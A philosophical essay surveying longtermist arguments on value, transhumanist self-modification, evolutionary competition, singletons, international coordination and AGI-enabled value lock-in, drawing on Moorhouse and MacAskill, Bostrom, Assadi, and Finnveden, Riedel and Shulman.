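Their main example, "common-sense utopia", contains a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. It might still go wrong in ways its inhabitants did not notice. It might be far too small, or give digital minds lives much worse than they could have had. Its people might also act on a mistaken theory of well-being, and no choice is safe on every reasonable view. Filling the stars with machines that felt only bliss would lose almost everything on an objective-list theory,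 while a hedonist might say that people who pursued knowledge and friendship instead had wasted most of their resources.

To show how one flaw could have such a large effect, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating value as a product of several factors. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the series, gives an example with six factors scored from 0 to 1. Five score between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth scores 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021.

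Suppose the mathematicians score 0.9 each for happiness, knowledge and freedom, and 0.1 each for friendship and for humour and art. These scores are invented, but they show what multiplication does:

- Average: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.58.
- Product: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.007.

The civilisation is mostly great if the factors add up, but almost worthless compared with the best if they multiply. The same is true of futures in general. Consider a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factors are multiplied, the average score is about 0.03, only one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and about 1.5 per cent reach half of that. If they are averaged instead, about 69 per cent of futures reach half the score that only one in a thousand reaches.

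The pessimistic result therefore comes largely from the decision to multiply. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, because pleasure and friendship seem to require someone who experiences them. It is less plausible for friendship, since the life of a contented hermit with no friends would then be worth nothing. A mixed formula, in which consciousness multiplies everything and friendship adds to the total, would leave the mathematicians with a good deal of value.

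Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that does not depend on the product model. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The best way to use each galaxy may also be far better than almost any other. On this view, even at the lower score of 0.007, mathematicians who filled every galaxy would be worth about 146 million times as much as an ideal society that stayed in ours, despite their alien values.

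Many people will take this as a reason to put an upper limit on value. Suppose that *x* units of good things add *x*/(1 + *x*) to a future's value, which never reaches 1, and that *x* units of bad things subtract the same amount. Ten units of good and one of bad are then worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, which is less than the 0.83 that five units of good are worth alone. Small amounts of suffering therefore become extremely important. On one version of this view, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe would fail to be mostly great if only one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad things. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the first future is worth 0.9, more than the second. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, would become mostly great if one happy solar system were added. Moorhouse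 and MacAskill find it strange that so small an addition could matter so much, and they think it more natural to count the good and the bad separately. Since a future must then contain almost nothing bad to be mostly great, they conclude that most plausible views, with or without an upper limit, make a mostly great future a narrow target.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, argued that if value depends on a great many factors, correcting one mistake still leaves many others, and the future remains far from the best. More is therefore at stake in worlds where people tend to get all the factors right together. MacAskill answered that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. Moorhouse added that linking the factors could help a great deal even if none of them improved on average. In the five-factor model, the average value rises from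 1/32 to 1/6 if all the factors always have the same score.

The gamble in the definition is many people's strongest reason for doubt. If value is proportional to resources, a one in 100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems fanatical. Moorhouse has since said that the option with the highest expected value need not be the right one to choose. He also warns against treating a future as empty because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

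## Conditions for a benign transhumanist future

People who disagree about what future minds should value may still agree on how humanity should go about changing itself. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom gives three basic conditions: global security, technological progress and wide access. Security comes first because nobody could explore posthuman life after extinction, or after a disaster that permanently ruined humanity's prospects. Progress matters because people cannot overcome ageing, disease or poor memory without better tools.

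He uses "wide access" to mean that everybody, ideally, should have the opportunity to become posthuman. He wants this partly for fairness and partly because more people would then explore more ways of living. He asks readers to imagine killing everyone now alive, instantly and painlessly, and replacing them with six billion similar people. This would be wrong because the people killed had not agreed to die. He concludes that as many living people as possible should get the chance to become posthuman, and that merely adding new posthumans or replacing us with them would be worse. The example does not apply to Shiller's proposal for artificial successors, which involves no killing.

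Bostrom also wants people to decide for themselves whether to use enhancements, and which ones. People differ over what would improve them, and centrally directed attempts to create better people, such as eugenics, have a poor record. He would consider restricting a choice that substantially affects others, but their disgust at it would not normally be reason enough.

That exception could cover many cases. If half the applicants for a job took a drug that doubled their working memory, the rest would be legally free to refuse it but might never get the job. Uploads living at subsistence might be unable to pay for their hardware if they refused a change that made them more efficient. Free choice therefore depends on how much competition people face, which no individual controls.

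### Choosing to become someone else

A person also has to decide whether to become someone with different values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes the standards they judge it by. Agar worries that an enhanced person might approve of a choice that was wrong by their earlier values.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, replies that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will care about different things afterwards. Children generally want to grow up even if they sense that adults have other priorities. Our present values include some openness to changing them, so a change of values is not in itself a reason to refuse.

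Nobody has undergone radical enhancement, so people considering it have no examples to observe, whereas people considering having a child can watch parents. Blackford therefore thinks moderate enhancement should come before radical enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide what to do next. He adds that enhancement should not weaken the empathy that people's bonds depend on.

Extending life gradually could test predictions about its harms. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would become unbearably boring, and Agar expects people who did not age to develop an extreme fear of accidents. Blackford considers both claims speculative. If a treatment added twenty healthy years, people could find out whether its users became bored or fearful before anyone tried to add two hundred, though this would take decades.

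Bostrom points out that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year, without access to the technologies he hopes for. He treats this as a reason to avoid such delays and move as quickly as possible, other things being equal. This is a strong argument for research on ageing, but a much weaker one for technology that edits motives such as envy, because few people die for lack of it.

Bostrom thinks careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable, because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the alternatives. He also suggests that people can add a lot to their abilities and remain the same person if they keep most of their important memories, activities and feelings. But new abilities may change those feelings. For example, someone who learnt to think a thousand times faster might find conversation with old friends intolerable.

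### Safety pacts

Pauses help only if somebody can recognise a bad change and undo it. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for this purpose in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Before modifying themselves, a person would give trusted agents the power to reverse the modification if the agents believed it had changed the person in a way the original person would not have approved of. An upload could give an unmodified copy of itself the authority to reverse the change within a set time.

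An unmodified copy would know what the original wanted and could watch the modified version without sharing its new tastes, so the decision would not be left entirely to someone whose standards had just changed. But the outcome would depend heavily on which copy judges.

In the model of random one-unit changes, people accept values up to two units from their own. A fresh copy of the person made before every change would therefore approve each step, and the person's values could still drift without limit. If the first copy kept its authority permanently, no accepted version would be more than two units from it. This would prevent unlimited drift but also block any larger improvement, however good the reasons for it. As a compromise, recent copies could judge small changes, and the first copy could be woken at long intervals to hear the arguments for the changes made since.

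Reversal also affects the person who exists after the change, who may want to stay that way. Undoing a change after a week might be like sobering up, but undoing it after ten years could erase friendships and memories, and might amount to killing someone. A short time limit on reversal reduces this problem but leaves less time to notice effects that emerge slowly. Allowing reversal would also give a dishonest overseer the power to rewrite somebody's mind.

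Even perfect pacts would protect only people who wanted to keep their values. Someone eager to become a fitness maximiser would not sign one, and a few such people are enough for selection to act on.

### Changing what is fit

Bostrom thinks a society could stop maximisers from taking over either by preventing them from arising or by changing the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well.

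Bostrom thinks trying to prevent new motives from arising would fail. Uploads could avoid random copying errors, but new motives could also come from learning, persuasion, enhancement or an unforeseen combination of mental modules. Preventing all of these might require a society that banned experiments and social change. Some people would also already copy themselves freely if they could, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. He would still support narrower measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

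Bostrom thinks changing the conditions of competition is more promising, because laws and customs already help to determine who prospers. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but this would lose its economic benefits, so he prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He does not want to eliminate all other agents, because many would be harmless or useful. Robots that owned property but had no experiences might even leave eudaemonic agents with more resources, if the robots added more to the world's wealth than they kept.

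Suppose that maximisers and eudaemonic agents each begin with 100 units of wealth, and that the maximisers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a period and the eudaemonic agents' by 2 per cent. After one period they have 103 and 102 units. If the government moves 0.5 units from the maximisers to the eudaemonic agents, each group has 102.5, so both have grown by 2.5 per cent. The tax takes 0.5 per cent of the maximisers' initial wealth, or a sixth of their earnings. If the government repeats the tax at this rate every period, neither group overtakes the other.

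This works only if the recipients invest the whole subsidy. If they spent a third of it on music and friendship, as they do with their other earnings, the government would have to transfer 0.6 units, and both groups would grow by 2.4 per cent.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who value eudaemonic lives may not pay for them without a tax. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might spend the money on something else. Rich maximisers might also steal from eudaemonic agents or influence the law in their own favour. And if some eudaemonic agents or their offspring lost their values, at least as many agents would have to change in the opposite direction to compensate.

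### Why Bostrom thinks this requires a singleton

The transfer keeps the groups level within one society, but it slows that society down. Suppose a neighbouring power consists entirely of maximisers, collects no such tax and grows by 3 per cent a period. If it starts with a tenth of the first society's wealth, it draws level after

*t* = ln 10 / ln(1.03 / 1.025) ≈ 473 periods.

After another 473 periods, the rival society is ten times as rich as the first. The first society's subsidy has stopped selection among its citizens, but selection now acts between the two societies. The first society's government might foresee this and abolish the subsidy long before the rival caught up. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it grew more slowly.

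He considers whether a war could lead to the same result. Some eudaemonic agents might join the coalition that ends up winning. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, these agents would be safe after the victory. But such an alliance would be a kind of singleton, and he thinks it better to create one without a war.

A singleton that settled space would also have to keep distant colonies from becoming rivals. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one requiring their offspring to share that desire. As technology improved, colonists would have to check more carefully that their offspring did share it, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

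Checks against defection would have to improve quickly, because a lineage can be certain to defect eventually even if the chance of defection in each generation approaches zero. This happens if the chances in successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that no generation ever defects is one half. A single lineage that escaped the checks might be enough to restart the competition.

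The argument for a singleton assumes both that eudaemonic lives slow growth and that a richer rival can overwhelm a poorer one. But leisure and friendship might make agents more productive, in which case such lives would need no subsidy. A society might also be able to defend itself against a much richer neighbour.

### Assadi's alternatives

Such a defence is one of three arrangements that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many powers.

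Following the sociologist Max Weber, Assadi defines a government as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. A world government might grow out of present international bodies if they gained the power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot send troops. A world government might also arise by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take another country from 15 to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and several countries might accelerate at the same time.

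Coordination can succeed without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved one place each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They monitored compliance and enforced the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the case well known. The example is encouraging, but the fishers had the advantage of working near one another.

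Great powers find this harder because they hide information from each other. The United States might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to stop the retaliation. Great powers also struggle to make binding promises. If two countries agreed that one had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could split the disputed resources 60–40 instead of fighting. But the stronger country might then use its larger share to demand more.

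Assadi discusses several remedies, including reliable lie detectors and large deposits that a country would lose if it broke a treaty. Rivals might also jointly build robots to enforce their agreements, but a 2015 contest showed how one side could cheat. Entrants had to write an apparently innocent program for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept. Assadi also doubts that showing each other their code would necessarily let advanced AI systems cooperate almost perfectly, because neural networks may not be much easier to read than brains.

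A treaty that every power helped to enforce could count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition but would not be a government by Assadi's, so their disagreement on this point is mostly about terms. They disagree more substantively about defence. Assadi thinks that separate societies could live as they liked if none could conquer another.

Distance protected the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean from farming peoples until navigation improved. It may protect societies more permanently in the far future, because the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies within tens of billions of years. Until then, a society might have to keep competing and postpone living by its other values.

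Assadi uses the three arrangements to put a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defence).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier arrangements having failed. Assadi recommends no figures. Giving each arrangement an even chance produces a limit of 12.5 per cent, and bringing the limit below 1 per cent requires giving each a chance of almost 80 per cent. The formula assumes that nothing else could stop competition from determining the future. It also leaves out extinction, so the result has to be multiplied by the chance that humanity survives. Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be.

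### Bargains between different values

Any of these arrangements could stop unwanted competition without settling which values should shape the future instead. Assadi counts a compromise as a chosen future even if nobody gets exactly what they want. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people who never agree could still reach a mostly great future by trading with each other.

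Trade works best when people want different things. Suppose one group wants a familiar human life in the Milky Way and cares little about the rest of the universe, while another wants as many good lives as possible, wherever they are. If they divided every galaxy equally, each would get half of what it wanted. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took the roughly 20 billion other galaxies within reach, the first would get everything it wanted and the second almost everything.

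Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have less to gain from dividing them up. They might do better by putting the same resources to a use that both value. If one cared about happiness and the other about beauty, they could create happy minds in beautiful surroundings. If this gave each group 90 per cent of what it could have achieved with all the resources, both would do much better than if they worked separately with half each.

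Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could undo these gains. A group might threaten to create suffering unless others met its demands, and might carry out the threat if some refused. The outcome of bargaining also depends on who starts with power. If a few people controlled everything, they would have no need to bargain with anyone who held better values. Animals and digital minds without property or votes would have to rely on others caring about them.

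Assadi suggests that bargains might become easier as people grow richer, because each extra unit of wealth would matter less to them. He notes that this depends on present human psychology. It would not apply to a maximiser, which always has a use for more.

### Whether such arrangements could last

A world order that collapsed after a million years would still leave nearly all the future to competition. With a one in 10,000 chance of collapse each century, it would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. An even chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk of about one in 14 million each century. No human institution has come close to either figure.

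An order that achieved this would be an example of lock-in. The physicist Jess Riedel, cited in *what is lock in*, restricts the term to a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) with unchanging values. AGI here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make such stability possible. AGI could preserve a detailed record of someone's values without loss. With enough investment, people could build institutions of AI systems that reliably pursued those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

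Preserving the record is the easiest part. An institution could keep three copies and correct any one that disagreed with the other two. If each copy independently had a one in a million chance of developing a particular error between checks, the chance that two or more would share it would be about three in a trillion. But exact copies would not determine how to apply old instructions to new cases. The AI systems would need to use judgement, which they could check by consulting a restarted original.

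The argument shows that lock-in may be technically possible, but not that anyone will achieve it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that people can give AI systems the intended values. The most powerful countries would also have to agree. Even then, an alien civilisation might eventually arrive, and Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the same problem of competition would return at every such meeting.

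Medicine could make human regimes more durable too, since, as Assadi observes, leaders who did not age could stay in office indefinitely. The longer lives that Bostrom wants for everyone would remove death as one of the usual ways societies have escaped bad rulers and mistaken ideas.

### The case against a permanent order

Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton could reduce some risks but also make it more likely that an oppressive regime would become global and permanent. He therefore separates the question of what people should do now from his argument that only a singleton could control evolution.

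A worldwide tyranny would have no free neighbours to inspire reform. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that it could stop innovating without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might even make the regime more secure, because rulers who forbade all change would not have to work out which changes threatened them.

Even an order without tyrants could decay. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to "rot" as they age. Competition normally replaces a failing company or state with a healthier one, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. This fits Hanson's view of cultural drift and suggests that a singleton might protect a culture from competition but still let it decline in another way.

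Carlsmith compares preventing dangerous competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He also warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He still favours some limits on competition.

The acceptable risk of tyranny depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose that a good world order is worth 1, a tyranny 0 and continued competition 0.4. Creating the order is better on average if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of turning out well. If a tyranny is instead worth −1, as bad as the good order is good, the required chance rises to 70 per cent. Nobody knows what these values should be, but someone who fears permanent oppression more than the loss of eudaemonic lives should demand much better odds.

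In reply to part of this objection, Bostrom points out that a singleton could leave people free to experiment and intervene only when something endangered its constitution. But limiting how many copies people made of themselves might require inspecting what ran on every powerful computer. Even if the government rarely used this power, the inspection system it had built would be very useful to a tyrant.

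The constitution's founders could make it expire unless people voted to renew it. This would let later generations correct mistakes, but it would also give maximisers a reason to campaign against renewal, and a single lost vote might permanently restart the competition. Founders who worried more about that danger would be more tempted to make their own decisions permanent.
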